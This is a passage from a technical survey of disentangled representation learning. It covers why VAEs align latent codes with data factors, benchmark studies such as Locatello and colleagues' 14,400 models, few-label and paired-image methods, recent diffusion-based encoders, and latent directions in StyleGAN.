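Rolínek and colleagues prove the general result for an optimisation over noise levels and over a separate rotation at each data point, with the error of the mean code held constant. Every local minimum is global, and all of them have orthogonal columns. A real network cannot rotate its code independently at each data point, so the theorem implies that training favours orthogonal columns but may not reach them. *Beyond Diagonal Covariance* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion and treats it as a drawback, because requiring nearly orthogonal columns everywhere severely restricts what a decoder can represent.

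Orthogonality is also different from alignment with particular directions in the data. Zietlow, Rolínek and Martius (2021), in *Demystifying Inductive Biases for β-VAE Based Architectures*, prove this alignment for linear VAEs, which recover the principal components, one per coordinate. They offer the result only as a guide for nonlinear VAEs, which should follow the principal directions of the data near each point and will recover the factors if those directions match the factors' directions.

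### Allen's exact relation

The derivation so far treats the decoder as linear over the range of the noise. Allen (2024), in *Unpicking Data at the Seams*, starts from a relation that needs no such approximation. Suppose the decoder $d(z)$ has Gaussian output noise with variance $s^2$. Then the best Gaussian posterior for a picture $x$ has a covariance Σ that satisfies

$$\Sigma^{-1}=I+\frac{1}{\beta s^2}\,\mathbb{E}_{q(z\mid x)}\Big[J^\top J-\big(x-d(z)\big)^\top H\Big]$$

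The diagonal of $J^\top J$ holds the squared column lengths, and its other entries are the dot products between columns. $H$ contains the decoder's second derivatives, so the last term corrects for curvature. If the average in brackets has nonzero off-diagonal entries, the best posterior has correlated noise, which a diagonal posterior can only approximate. Training then improves the objective by moving towards a decoder that makes the whole bracket diagonal.

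This does not guarantee orthogonal columns. The curvature term could cancel the dot products, and the relation constrains only an average over the posterior. Allen assumes no cancellation and treats the relation as if it held at each point, citing measurements in which $J^\top J$ alone is roughly diagonal. Allen's summary, *Disentangling Disentanglement*, says that diagonal covariances don't necessarily imply orthogonal columns, but that training searches for such a solution if one exists.

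Under these assumptions, the columns of the decoder's Jacobian are orthogonal, and the length of each column depends only on its own coordinate. Allen proves that these two properties together are equivalent to a form of disentanglement in which the density of the decoder's noiseless outputs is a product of independent one-dimensional densities, one along the curve that each coordinate traces out, which Allen calls a seam.

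The condition on column lengths is stricter than it looks. Polar coordinates fail it, because the column for the angle θ has length $r$. The code for hue and size that Gupta and colleagues studied also fails it, because a step in hue changes more pixels on a larger object. If both properties hold, one can rescale each coordinate separately until equal steps produce equal changes everywhere. This is possible only if the pictures form a surface that is flat in the sense that a rolled sheet of paper is flat and a dome is not. Even simple rendered shapes can violate this, so a VAE may approach the ideal that the theorem describes but will often not reach it.

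### Why a larger β helps

In Allen's relation, β appears only in the product $\beta s^2$. With Gaussian output noise, raising β is therefore equivalent to assuming that the pictures are noisier, which widens the posteriors. Allen suggests that wider posteriors help in two ways. They make the pressure towards orthogonality act over a larger region around each code, and they make the regions of neighbouring pictures overlap, so the decoder has to satisfy several constraints at the same points. This overlap also makes β-VAE outputs blurry, because a code that could belong to several pictures decodes to a weighted average of them.

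The size of the pressure can be calculated for a decoder that is linear near a point. *The structure of variational autoencoder latent spaces and its consequences for representation* (2026) gives the cost of a diagonal posterior compared with an unrestricted Gaussian one as

$$\Delta=\tfrac12\Big[\sum_j\ln P_{jj}-\ln\det P\Big],\qquad P=I+\frac{J^\top J}{\tau^2}$$

where $\tau^2$ plays the role of $\beta s^2$. For the decoder with singular values 2 and 1, rotated by 45 degrees and with an output variance of 0.01, Δ is about 0.22 nats when β = 1. The β-VAE objective multiplies this cost by β, so at β = 4 the rotation costs about 0.86 nats, while the weight on the reconstruction error has not changed. Alignment therefore matters more in comparison with accuracy.

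In a linear VAE, a direction stays in the code only if the variance of the data along it exceeds $\beta s^2$, so raising β further eventually removes weak factors.

Allen trained VAEs with ten latent coordinates on dSprites, which has five factors. As β increased, the MIG and the diagonality of the terms in the relation broadly rose together with diagonal posteriors, but showed no clear trend with full-covariance posteriors. In a preliminary test, Allen gradually lowered β from 1 to 0.001 during training, which gave both sharp reconstructions and good disentanglement. This would make sense if the early, noisy stage of training sets the axes and the later stage only sharpens the reconstructions.

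### Gaussian factors

Allen concludes that a VAE can identify independent factors even if all of them are Gaussian. This appears to contradict linear ICA and the work of Simon and colleagues, both of which allow at most one Gaussian factor.

The two-output decoder shows why both can be right. If its two factors are independent standard Gaussians, the outputs have variances of 4 and 1 and form an elongated cloud. A model with orthogonal columns and standard Gaussian coordinates can fit this cloud only if its columns lie along the long and short axes. If both singular values were 1, the cloud would be round and any rotation would fit. Allen's theorem excludes round clouds by requiring the matrix of second derivatives of the log-density to have distinct eigenvalues, which are −1/4 and −1 for the elongated cloud.

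Simon and colleagues reach the same limit by a different argument in their appendix. They prove that a rotation can go undetected only if it mixes factors whose columns have equal lengths and also leaves the distribution of the factors unchanged. Allowing at most one Gaussian factor prevents this, and so do unequal column lengths. Neither theorem is a special case of the other. Two uniform factors meet Simon and colleagues' condition on the distribution, but the log-density of a uniform distribution is flat, so both of Allen's eigenvalues are zero.

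However, a linear VAE can satisfy Allen's identification result without recovering the original factors. If the real factors act through the rotated columns, (1.41, 0.71) and (−1.41, 0.71), they produce exactly the same elongated cloud, and a linear VAE still returns its long and short axes. Allen regards the original rotation as immaterial because the data contain no trace of it, and indeed no method could recover it from the same data. But someone trying to control one of the real factors would get a coordinate that changes both. With Gaussian factors, a linear VAE finds the principal components, which are the real factors only if those factors act on the data orthogonally. Allen handles this in the nonlinear theorem by assuming that the true generator has the same two properties as the learned decoder.

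### Doubts about the linear approximation

Bhowal, Soni and Rambhatla (2024), in *Why do Variational Autoencoders Really Promote Disentanglement?*, object that real decoders are too nonlinear for the argument of Rolínek and colleagues. They model the decoder near each code as a matrix $M$ followed by a nonlinear function, and show that the same pressure makes the columns of $M$ orthogonal. Because the nonlinear function acts after $M$, the resulting changes in the pixels are generally not orthogonal. Their conclusion is therefore weaker, since Simon and colleagues define factors by their effects on the output, not on an intermediate layer.

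Bhowal and colleagues fitted both approximations to trained VAEs, β-VAEs and β-TCVAEs on four data sets. The nonlinear version had a lower error in 11 of the 12 cases, by about 4% to 15%. The exception was the β-VAE on MPI3D, a data set of pictures of objects on a robot arm, where the nonlinear version's error was 0.80 and the linear version's was 0.52. When they approximated only the extra error caused by noise, the gain was smaller, from 0.2% to 9%. A more flexible function should fit somewhat better anyway, so these results show that the linear approximation is imperfect, but not that it misses the main effect. They still find that models with more orthogonal columns in $M$ have higher MIG, and they leave the precise alignment of the code as an open question.

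### Removing the diagonal posterior

If the explanation is right, letting the encoder use correlated noise should make the alignment disappear. Rolínek and colleagues tested this with a β-VAE that outputs a full covariance matrix for each picture. On dSprites, the disentanglement score, a variant of MIG, fell from 0.33 to 0.12, close to the 0.09 of a plain autoencoder with no noise. Their measure of distance from orthogonality rose from 0.76 to 1.73, compared with 1.86 for a random decoder.

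Simon and colleagues went further and replaced the diagonal Gaussian with a normalising flow, which can represent much more complicated posteriors. They kept the architecture, the training procedure and the pressure from the prior unchanged, and trained each model ten times on dSprites and on 3DShapes, a set of images of coloured objects in a simple room.

| Score | dSprites, diagonal | dSprites, flow | 3DShapes, diagonal | 3DShapes, flow |
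|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCI disentanglement | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.18 |
| MIG | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.23 | 0.06 |
| SAP | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| β-VAE score | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.97 | 0.80 |
| FactorVAE score | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.71 |

All five scores fell on both data sets. A more flexible posterior can match the prior better, so the scores should have risen if independence were the main cause of disentanglement. But a flow changes more than the correlation of the noise, so this experiment alone cannot show which change lowered the scores. The full-covariance model changes only the correlation, and it produced the same kind of drop. Together, the two experiments are strong evidence that the diagonal posterior is a major cause of the alignment.

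A diagonal posterior does not produce the alignment reliably. On 3DShapes, the DCI scores of the ordinary β-VAE had a standard deviation of 0.30 across the ten runs, more than half of their mean, compared with only 0.04 for the flow version. Some runs with a diagonal posterior must have been nearly as entangled as those without one. This may be because Allen's relation constrains the decoder only on average and near the codes of the training images.

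### Changing the pictures but not the factors

If the posterior only makes VAEs follow the local principal directions of the data, the data must supply directions that match the factors. Michlo (2022), in *Disentanglement using Vaes resembles distance learning and requires overlapping data*, makes a related argument, that the main contributor to disentanglement is the interaction between the data and the reconstruction term. Zietlow and colleagues tested the role of the data by altering it as follows:

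1. They trained a β-VAE many times on the same pictures and kept the most disentangled and the most entangled model, as measured by MIG.
2. They froze both encoders and trained a third network to add a faint pattern to each picture. The pattern had to make the pictures easier to reconstruct from the entangled code and harder to reconstruct from the disentangled one.
3. They applied the patterns to the whole data set and trained new models on it from scratch.

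The pattern depended only on the picture's factors, so the altered data had the same factors in the same combinations. No pixel could change by more than 0.1 on dSprites or 0.175 on Shapes3D (also called 3DShapes). As a control, the researchers added random noise of the same maximum size. The table gives the average MIG over ten runs.

| Method | Shapes3D, original | Shapes3D, altered | Shapes3D, noise | dSprites, original | dSprites, altered | dSprites, noise |
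|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 0.60 | 0.09 | 0.66 | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| FactorVAE | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.58 | 0.24 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| SlowVAE | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| PCL | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

The result is clear on Shapes3D, where the designed pattern lowered the β-VAE's score almost to 0.06, the score of a plain autoencoder, while random noise of the same size did not lower it. The dSprites result is weaker, because noise alone lowered the β-VAE's score considerably and lowered FactorVAE's more than the designed pattern did. Zietlow and colleagues explain that dSprites images differ little from one another, so noise can hide the weaker factors, such as orientation.

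Permutation contrastive learning (PCL) trains a classifier on sequences, exploiting the way factors persist over time. It is not a VAE and has no diagonal posterior. Its scores hardly changed after the alterations, so the factors remained recoverable. However, PCL uses information about time that a β-VAE lacks, so this result does not show that the factors could be recovered from still images alone. SlowVAE also learns from sequences, and the factors are provably identifiable under its assumptions, but its score on Shapes3D fell by three quarters. In practice, it seems to have relied on the same local directions as the other VAEs.

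Such faint patterns can rotate a code because the encoder's noise covers only a small neighbourhood of each code, so the effect depends on how quickly the picture changes there, not how far it changes overall. Suppose the two-output decoder has a third output equal to $0.05\sin\big(100(v_1+v_2)\big)$, where $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the factors. This output never moves more than 0.05 from zero, but its slope reaches 5. Where it is steepest, the aligned columns become (2, 0, 5) and (0, 1, 5), and the product of their lengths is about 27.5. For the code rotated by 45 degrees, the product is only about 11.5. If the noise is small compared with the ripple's wavelength of about 0.06, the rotated code now has a much lower loss, even though a person would hardly notice the change in the outputs.

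Retuning the models did not solve the problem. Much stronger regularisation recovered some of the lost MIG, but only once the models had begun to switch off coordinates needed to represent the factors. Zietlow and colleagues discarded runs with fewer active coordinates than factors.

### Why the baselines differ

Zietlow and colleagues report a MIG of 0.60 for an unmodified β-VAE on the same coloured objects, while Simon and colleagues report 0.23. Simon and colleagues also report a score of 0.53, but that is a DCI score and isn't comparable with either MIG. Both groups averaged ten runs, and differences between runs are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

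Zietlow and colleagues' set-up favours a higher score. They gave each model exactly as many coordinates as there are factors, and used regularisation strengths from earlier papers or better ones they found themselves. Simon and colleagues followed the benchmark of Locatello and colleagues, which normally gives every model ten coordinates. Spare coordinates can duplicate a factor, which lowers MIG. The baseline therefore reflects these choices as much as the VAE, and the useful comparisons are within each paper, where only the posterior or the pictures changed.

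### What this implies for natural data

The experiment by Zietlow and colleagues shows that a high score on Shapes3D depends on a property of the pictures that cannot be inferred from a list of their factors. They designed their patterns to defeat VAEs, so the experiment does not show that ordinary photographs would do the same. They consider it an open question whether real data reliably have this property.

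Natural data probably often lack the structure that leads variational autoencoders to align with the factors. Some attributes have similar rather than orthogonal effects on the output, like dust and heavy elements in the galaxy spectra. Others have effects of nearly equal strength, which makes the choice of axes arbitrary. Attributes with weak effects may get no coordinate at all. A slight smile, for example, changes far fewer pixels than a new background. Fine textures, such as hair or leaves, could act like the ripple in the example and dominate the local directions, but none of these experiments tested this conjecture.

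The effect may be weaker outside rendered scenes. Rolínek and colleagues found that, compared with a random decoder, an ordinary VAE reduced the distance from orthogonality by 42% on dSprites, 36% on small pictures of clothing and 25% on handwritten digits. Even a perfectly orthogonal decoder might not separate the factors a person wants. *The structure of variational autoencoder latent spaces* describes codes that are locally orthogonal but still mix the class of an object with a continuous factor. For handwritten digits, one coordinate of such a code might change the slant of a 4 and then, further along, turn it into a 9.

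## Benchmark comparisons of disentanglement methods

Researchers usually compare disentanglement methods on some of the same five collections of small pictures, all with known factors.

| Data set | Pictures | Factors |
|---|---|---|
| dSprites | White shapes on a black background | Shape, size, orientation, horizontal position, vertical position |
| Shapes3D | A rendered object in a simple room | Floor, wall and object colour; object size and shape; viewing angle |
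| Cars3D | Rendered cars | Car, camera elevation, viewing angle |
| SmallNORB | Photographs of toys | Type of toy, camera elevation, viewing angle, lighting |
| MPI3D | A robot arm holding an object | Object colour, shape and size; camera height; background colour; two joint positions of the arm |

MPI3D exists both as photographs of a real arm and in rendered versions.

These collections are much tidier than natural data. *Structured Coupling for Flow Matching* (2026), which uses two of them, lists 17,568 pictures for Cars3D, one for every combination of 183 cars, 4 elevations and 24 angles. Shapes3D also includes every combination, in 480,000 pictures. Experimenters normally draw each factor independently, with every value equally likely, so the factors are not linked the way altitude and temperature are. Simon and colleagues' condition that every combination must be possible holds automatically.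 Locatello and colleagues add that the factors are few and that no hidden cause connects them. Zietlow and colleagues showed, by altering the data sets, that the pictures themselves also suit VAEs.

### Fourteen thousand models

Locatello and colleagues compared disentanglement scores on models from a controlled test of six training methods: β-VAE, FactorVAE, β-TCVAE, AnnealedVAE, DIP-VAE-I and DIP-VAE-II. AnnealedVAE holds the KL term near a target that rises during training, so that the model can encode one factor at a time. DIP-VAE-I and DIP-VAE-II push the latent coordinates towards zero correlation and equal variance, the first for the encoder's means and the second for codes sampled with noise.

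They trained each method with six regularisation strengths and 50 random seeds on eight data sets, for a total of 14,400 models. Five of the data sets were those in the table, using the photographic version of MPI3D. The other three were harder versions of dSprites: one with randomly coloured shapes, one with a noisy background, and one with the shapes placed on patches of Edvard Munch's painting *The Scream*. Every model used the same convolutional architecture, had ten latent coordinates and was trained for 300,000 steps.

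No method was consistently best. The choice of objective explained 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores on average. Objective and regularisation strength together explained 59%, and the rest was due to the random seed. A model with a bad setting often outscored one with a good setting because of a luckier seed.

These averages hide large differences between scores. On average over the eight data sets, the seed accounts for about 10% of the variance in IRS, 26% in DCI disentanglement and 53% in SAP. The percentages also depend on the six strengths chosen for each method, because more extreme values would probably have produced more bad models and increased the share of variance due to strength. Even so, someone who trains a single model cannot tell from the method alone whether that model will be disentangled.

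### Choosing a model without labels

Quantities available from training, such as reconstruction error, do not reliably identify the best of many trained models. Locatello and colleagues therefore tested whether good settings carry over from a labeled data set to an unlabeled one. They picked the method and strength that scored best for one seed, then compared that setting with a random one under another seed. The table shows how often the chosen setting matched or beat the random one over 10,000 trials.

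| | Same score | Different score |
|---|---|---|
| Same data set | 81.9% | 62.1% |
| Different data set | 59.6% | 52.7% |

A blind choice would succeed slightly more than half the time, because ties count as successes, so 52.7% is almost no improvement. Settings transferred consistently only between dSprites and its coloured version. Reaching 81.9% requires labels for the data set in question, and the chosen setting still did worse than a random one almost a fifth of the time. Transferring a setting also provides no way to recognise a good seed.

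### Sampled codes and mean codes

The penalties achieved their immediate aim. For each model, Locatello and colleagues sampled codes for 10,000 pictures, fitted a Gaussian to them and calculated its total correlation. Stronger regularisation lowered the total correlation on all the data sets for the β-VAE and β-TCVAE. But people normally use the encoder's mean as the code, without the noise, and the total correlation of the means rose substantially with stronger regularisation for both methods.

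This is possible because noise can hide a correlation. Suppose the means of two coordinates have variance 0.1 and correlation 0.9, and the encoder adds independent noise with variance 0.9 to each. The sampled codes then have variance 1 and covariance 0.09, so their correlation is only 0.09. For two Gaussian variables with correlation ρ, the total correlation is

$$-\tfrac12\ln(1-\rho^2)$$

which is about 0.83 nats for the means and 0.004 nats for the samples. A stronger KL penalty pushes coordinates towards this noisy state, so a model can satisfy the penalty while its means remain closely related.

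DIP-VAE-I directly penalises correlation between the means, and its means were consistently close to uncorrelated. Yet it scored worse than the other methods on IRS and about the same on the other metrics. This fits the evidence from the diagonal posterior that statistical independence is not the main cause of disentanglement.

### Correlated factors

All eight data sets have independent factors. Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2020), in *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, removed this advantage in a study of 4,260 models. They chose two factors, $v_1$ and $v_2$, and drew training pictures so that the pair stayed close to a line:

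$$p(v_1,v_2)\propto e^{-(v_1-\alpha v_2)^2/2\sigma^2}$$

Here α matches the ranges of the two factors, and σ is the spread around the line in units of that range, so a smaller σ means a stronger correlation. They trained the same six methods with six strengths and five seeds, then measured how hard it was to separate each pair of factors in the code. Higher values in the table mean more entanglement.

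| Correlated pair | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.4 | σ = 0.7 | No correlation | Median of other pairs at σ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D: size and viewing angle | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| dSprites: orientation and horizontal position | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| MPI3D: the two joints | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

The effect is large on Shapes3D but much smaller on dSprites and MPI3D, perhaps because the models separated the factors in those datasets less well to begin with. In the Shapes3D model with the best DCI score at σ = 0.2, one coordinate moved along the line of correlation, changing size and angle together, and another moved across it. These are the principal directions of the correlated pair, as one would expect from the theory of Rolínek and colleagues. The problem did not show up in scores averaged over all the factors.

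Träuble and colleagues also prove that if the prior treats the coordinates as independent, as is usual, but the true factors are correlated, a model can match the distribution of the pictures exactly only if its code is entangled. A disentangled model would generate large objects at small angles far too often, because its prior cannot represent the correlation. In the impossibility theorem, by contrast, entangled and disentangled codes can fit the data equally well.

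A few labels removed much of the entanglement. The researchers identified the two entangled coordinates, fitted a linear regression from them to the true factors, and replaced the coordinates with the regression's predictions. With 100 labelled pictures, the entanglement of size and angle fell from 0.38 to 0.17 at σ = 0.2, and from 0.26 to 0.10 at σ = 0.4. With 10,000 labels, the entanglement at σ = 0.2 was only slightly lower, at 0.15. The method failed when the correlation was spread over more than two coordinates, or when a factor such as colour had no natural order.

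### A few labels

Labels can also help choose between models trained on independent factors. In *Disentangling Factors of Variation Using Few Labels*, Locatello, Tschannen and colleagues (2019) trained over 52,000 models on four data sets, using either 100 or 1,000 labelled images. A hundred labels cover 0.01% of dSprites and 0.5% of Cars3D.

In the first part of the study, the researchers trained 23,040 models without labels, in groups of 36 that shared a method but differed in regularization strength and random seed. They used labels only to pick a model from each group. MIG and DCI disentanglement scores calculated from 100 labeled examples generally agreed well with scores from a separate test set of 10,000 images. SAP was less reliable, partly because it requires a classifier for each factor, and 100 examples are too few to train one to distinguish 183 cars.

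The labels did not have to be precise. Grouping each factor's values into at most five categories or replacing 10% of the labels with random ones did little harm. Labelling only two of the factors hurt more, though the selection still worked. The researchers therefore recommend labelling many factors coarsely over labelling a few precisely.

In the second part, Locatello and colleagues used the labels in training, by adding a term to the objective that ties the code to the labelled factors. With as few as 100 labels, this gave better disentanglement than using the labels only to select models. Both approaches require someone to know what the factors are, which limits them to data that people can interpret.

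### Pairs that differ in few factors

Training on pairs of images avoids the need to label their factors. *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Locatello et al., 2020) assumes that the two images in a pair share some factors, but it doesn't require labels showing which ones. Two nearby frames from a video of a robot arm might form such a pair, because some joints will have moved while others stayed still.

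They prove that such pairs identify the factors if the number of changed factors is fixed and known, the factors are independent and continuous, and the generator is smooth and invertible. The set of shared factors must also vary enough across pairs to isolate each factor. For example, suppose the portraits in one pair share head angle and hair length, and those in another share head angle and skin brightness. Only head angle is shared in both pairs, so a code that keeps the right number of coordinates fixed in every pair must give head angle its own coordinate.

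Their practical method, Ada-GVAE, does not need to know how many factors changed. For each pair it works as follows:

1. Encode both pictures.
2. For each coordinate, calculate the KL divergence between the two encoder distributions.
3. Treat a coordinate as shared if its divergence is below the midpoint between the largest and smallest values.
4. Replace the two distributions of each shared coordinate with their average.
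5. Decode both pictures and train with the β-VAE objective.

A shared coordinate can then hold only one value for both pictures, so the model has to put whatever changed into the other coordinates.

The researchers trained 6,000 models on pairs of pictures and compared them with 9,000 trained on single pictures. They used reconstruction loss, which requires no labels, to choose between the models trained on pairs. The table compares Ada-GVAE's median scores with the highest median of the six methods trained on single pictures. The number of changed factors varied randomly from pair to pair.

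| Data set | DCI disentanglement, no pairs | DCI disentanglement, pairs | MIG, no pairs | MIG, pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | 0.30 | 0.48 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| Cars3D | 0.28 | 0.54 | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| Shapes3D | 0.71 | 0.95 | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| SmallNORB | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| MPI3D | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.28 |

The gains are clear on the three rendered data sets but smaller on SmallNORB and MPI3D, which consist of photographs. Locatello and colleagues note that VAEs struggle to reconstruct these photographs because the objects are too detailed or too small. When the latent code barely records a factor, it cannot separate that factor from the others.

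Ada-GVAE worked best when only one factor changed. As more factors changed, its results approached those of an ordinary β-VAE. Information about which factor had changed improved a related method's results when it was complete, but worsened them when other factors had changed too. The researchers made all the pairs by resampling known factors, so the experiment doesn't show how well pairs from real video would work.

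Training on pairs of images also helps when factors are correlated. Träuble and colleagues trained Ada-GVAE on pairs that differed in one factor. They drew that factor's new value from its distribution given the other factors, so the pairs preserved the correlation. On Shapes3D, the models often reached a perfect DCI score, however strong the correlation was.

### The strongest recent methods

Most of the highest scores of 2025 and 2026 come from models that combine an encoder with a diffusion model or a closely related model. *Disentangled Representation Learning via Flow Matching* (Chi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses flow matching, which trains a network to predict the velocity that carries random noise to an image code along a straight line. A second network, the encoder, turns each image into 20 tokens, each a list of numbers intended to represent one factor. The flow network receives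 the tokens through cross-attention, which lets each part of the image draw on different tokens. The method divides the predicted velocity among the tokens and penalises overlap between their shares.

The table gives the DCI disentanglement scores and standard deviations reported by Chi and colleagues. DAVA is a newer VAE method, and DisDiff, EncDiff and DyGA are earlier encoders built around diffusion models.

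| Method | Cars3D | Shapes3D | MPI3D, rendered |
|---|---|---|---|
| FactorVAE | 0.16 ± 0.02 | 0.61 ± 0.10 | 0.24 ± 0.05 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.14 ± 0.02 | 0.61 ± 0.11 | 0.24 ± 0.06 |
| DAVA | 0.23 ± 0.04 | 0.78 ± 0.03 | 0.30 ± 0.03 |
| DisDiff | 0.23 ± 0.02 | 0.72 ± 0.01 | 0.34 ± 0.06 |
| EncDiff | 0.28 ± 0.02 | 0.97 ± 0.03 | 0.69 ± 0.04 |
| DyGA | 0.41 ± 0.01 | 0.94 ± 0.00 | 0.63 ± 0.00 |
| Chi and colleagues | 0.49 ± 0.03 | 0.98 ± 0.03 | 0.71 ± 0.02 |

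Shapes3D is now nearly solved, as measured by DCI, without training on labels or paired examples. Joshi and colleagues show that DCI disentanglement can reach 1 even when the code leaves out some factors entirely, so a high DCI score alone would not show that a model captures every factor. But Chi and colleagues also report a FactorVAE score of 1.00, which a model could not achieve if it ignored a factor.

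Another strong method trains its encoder by mixing parts of different pictures' codes and checking that a diffusion decoder can turn the mixture into a realistic picture. *Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias* (2025) reports that this method has DCI scores of 0.37 on Cars3D, 0.84 on Shapes3D and 0.46 on MPI3D, and calls most of its results state of the art. Its comparison omits EncDiff, which scores higher on Shapes3D and MPI3D.

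The advantage over VAEs is probably smaller than the table suggests. Both papers give identical figures for the older VAEs, so at least one paper probably copied them instead of retraining the models. These figures are also low. FactorVAE's FactorVAE score on MPI3D is 0.15, close to the 0.14 expected from guessing among seven factors, whereas Locatello and colleagues found a median of 0.44 on the harder photographs. They also found a median DCI score of 0.28 for β-TCVAE on Cars3D, twice the figure in the table. The newer methods have other advantages. Chi and colleagues start from a pretrained image encoder, and they compress large codes with PCA before scoring them, so those scores do not measure the model's raw coordinates.

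Their experiments suggest that the architecture matters more than the penalty on overlap. Removing the penalty lowered the DCI score on MPI3D from 0.71 to 0.64. Keeping the penalty but replacing cross-attention with a simpler way of feeding in the tokens lowered it to 0.44. The number of tokens also mattered. On Cars3D, which has only three factors, the score was 0.20 with five tokens and 0.58 with thirty.

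Quantised disentanglement aims to recover only the interval that contains a factor's value, which is easier than recovering the value itself. *Operationalizing Quantized Disentanglement* (2025) introduces Cliff, a method that looks for abrupt changes in the density of the data that line up with the factors. Shapes3D does not clearly have such changes, but the paper reports that Cliff was still useful there. With too many coordinates, Cliff tended to store the same factor in several coordinates instead of mixing factors, which lowers completeness more than disentanglement.

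### Seeds and real images

It is still uncertain whether the newer methods depend less on the seed. On Shapes3D, the standard deviations in the table fall from about 0.10 for the older VAEs to 0.03 or less for the newer methods. Part of this drop is a ceiling effect, because scores near 1 have little room to vary. On rendered MPI3D, where scores are further from the ceiling, the standard deviations also fall for DyGA and for Chi and colleagues' method, but not for DisDiff. On Cars3D, they do not fall consistently.

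Recent papers also train far fewer models than the 50 per setting in the 14,000-model study. *Structured Coupling for Flow Matching* uses ten seeds. *From Core to Detail* (2026), which trains normalising flows that rank their coordinates by information content, uses three or four. *Diverse Dictionary Learning* (2026), which adds a penalty for dense Jacobians to FactorVAE, EncDiff and a GAN method, uses three. If scores follow a bell curve, three runs are consistent with a true standard deviation from half to six times the observed one, which is too wide a range to show that a method has become reliable.

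Tests on natural images are also limited. Chi and colleagues used the rendered version of MPI3D rather than the photographs, and their only real images were the celebrity portraits in celebA. On celebA, they measured how much better the best coordinate predicts each labelled attribute than the second best does. Their method and DyGA both scored 0.91, while FactorVAE scored 0.14, so the two newer encoders concentrate information about these attributes in single coordinates much more than FactorVAE does. However, like MIG, this score does not penalise a coordinate that carries two attributes.

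## Directions in pretrained image generators

Developers train most large image generators only to make realistic pictures, but researchers have found that moving along certain directions in these models' latent spaces turns a head, adds a smile or removes a background. Much of the early work used StyleGAN, a GAN whose design gives reason to expect such directions.

### StyleGAN's two latent spaces

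An ordinary GAN draws its code *z* from a fixed distribution, usually a Gaussian, and feeds it to the first layer of the generator. Karras, Laine and Aila (2018), in *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks*, argue that this makes some entanglement unavoidable. Suppose the training portraits include short-haired men and women and long-haired women, but no long-haired men. If masculinity and hair length each had a straight direction in Z, the space of these codes, some codes would combine high values of both and produce long-haired men. The Gaussian has no gap there, so the generator has to bend the two directions to avoid producing such images. Moving in a straight line through Z then changes both attributes. This problem does not appear in the usual benchmarks because they contain every combination of attributes equally often.

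StyleGAN adds a mapping network, normally of eight layers, that turns *z* into a second code *w*. Both codes have 512 numbers, but the distribution of *w* isn't fixed in advance. Its space, W, can therefore leave out combinations of factors that are absent from the training data while each factor still varies along a straight line. From *w* the model computes styles, which are numbers that rescale and shift the feature maps (grids of activity, one per learned pattern) in each of the generator's 18 layers. Karras and colleagues conjecture that training straightens W, because a disentangled code should make realistic images easier to generate. No term in the training objective measures straightness.

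They tested it with two measures. Perceptual path length is how much the picture visibly changes when the code takes a tiny step along the path between two random codes. Separability uses a linear boundary for each of 40 attributes, such as smiling. The score depends on how uncertain an attribute classifier's label $Y_i$ remains once one knows the side of the boundary $X_i$ on which the code lies:

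$$\text{separability}=\exp\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{40}H(Y_i\mid X_i)\Big)$$

Lower is better for both measures.

| Generator | Space | Path length | Separability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | Z | 412 | 10.8 |
| Traditional with mapping network | Z | 896 | 170.3 |
| Traditional with mapping network | W | 325 | 6.5 |
| StyleGAN without noise inputs | W | 446 | 3.6 |
| Full StyleGAN | W | 234 | 3.8 |

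The separability scores support the conjecture, although the exponential in the score exaggerates the gain. The average uncertainty per attribute falls from about 0.059 in the first row to 0.033 in the last. Adding the mapping network to the traditional generator also made Z much less separable, presumably because Z no longer had to be easy to generate images from.

Path length is weaker evidence of disentanglement. Without noise inputs, which supply random details such as the placement of single hairs, StyleGAN's path length was longer than the traditional generator's. Much of the improvement after noise was added therefore comes from the latent code no longer having to encode those details. Path length also rose slowly late in training while the images kept improving, which counts somewhat against the idea that realism favours a disentangled code.

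### Four ways to search

Even a well-organised W comes without labels, so someone who wants to age a face has to find the direction first. Shen, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *InterFaceGAN*, use a classifier:

1. Generate 500,000 faces and score each one for an attribute, using a network trained on celebA's labels.
2. Keep the 10,000 highest-scoring and the 10,000 lowest-scoring faces.
3. Fit a linear boundary between the codes of the two groups, using 70% of them.
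4. Take the unit vector *n* perpendicular to the boundary, and edit a face by changing its code to $z+\alpha n$.

In an older face generator, Progressive GAN, the boundaries correctly classified over 95% of the held-out extreme faces, but the reported minimum for the whole collection was only 75%. Shen and colleagues attribute a similar drop in StyleGAN's Z partly to unreliable labels for ambiguous faces. Excluding those faces certainly helped raise the 95% figure.

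*GANSpace* (Härkönen, Hertzmann and colleagues, 2020) finds directions without labels by sampling many latent codes *w* and applying PCA to them. On faces, the first component mainly changed gender expression, while the second mixed gender with head rotation. Applying the second component only to the first three layers rotated the head with less change in gender. In a cat generator, randomising the first eight of 512 components changed the pose and camera angle but roughly preserved the cat's appearance, whereas randomising eight arbitrary directions changed almost nothing. PCA therefore finds directions with large effects, but a person still has to try them on different layers, choose the useful ones and name them.

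A third method trains the directions themselves. Voynov and Babenko (2020), in *Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in the GAN Latent Space*, start with a matrix *A* whose columns are *K* candidate directions. They generate one picture from a random code and another after a step of size ε along column *k*. A second network sees both pictures and predicts *k* and ε. Training adjusts the directions and the predictor together to minimise

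$$\mathbb{E}\big[L_{\text{class}}(k,\hat k)+0.25\,|\varepsilon-\hat\varepsilon|\big]$$

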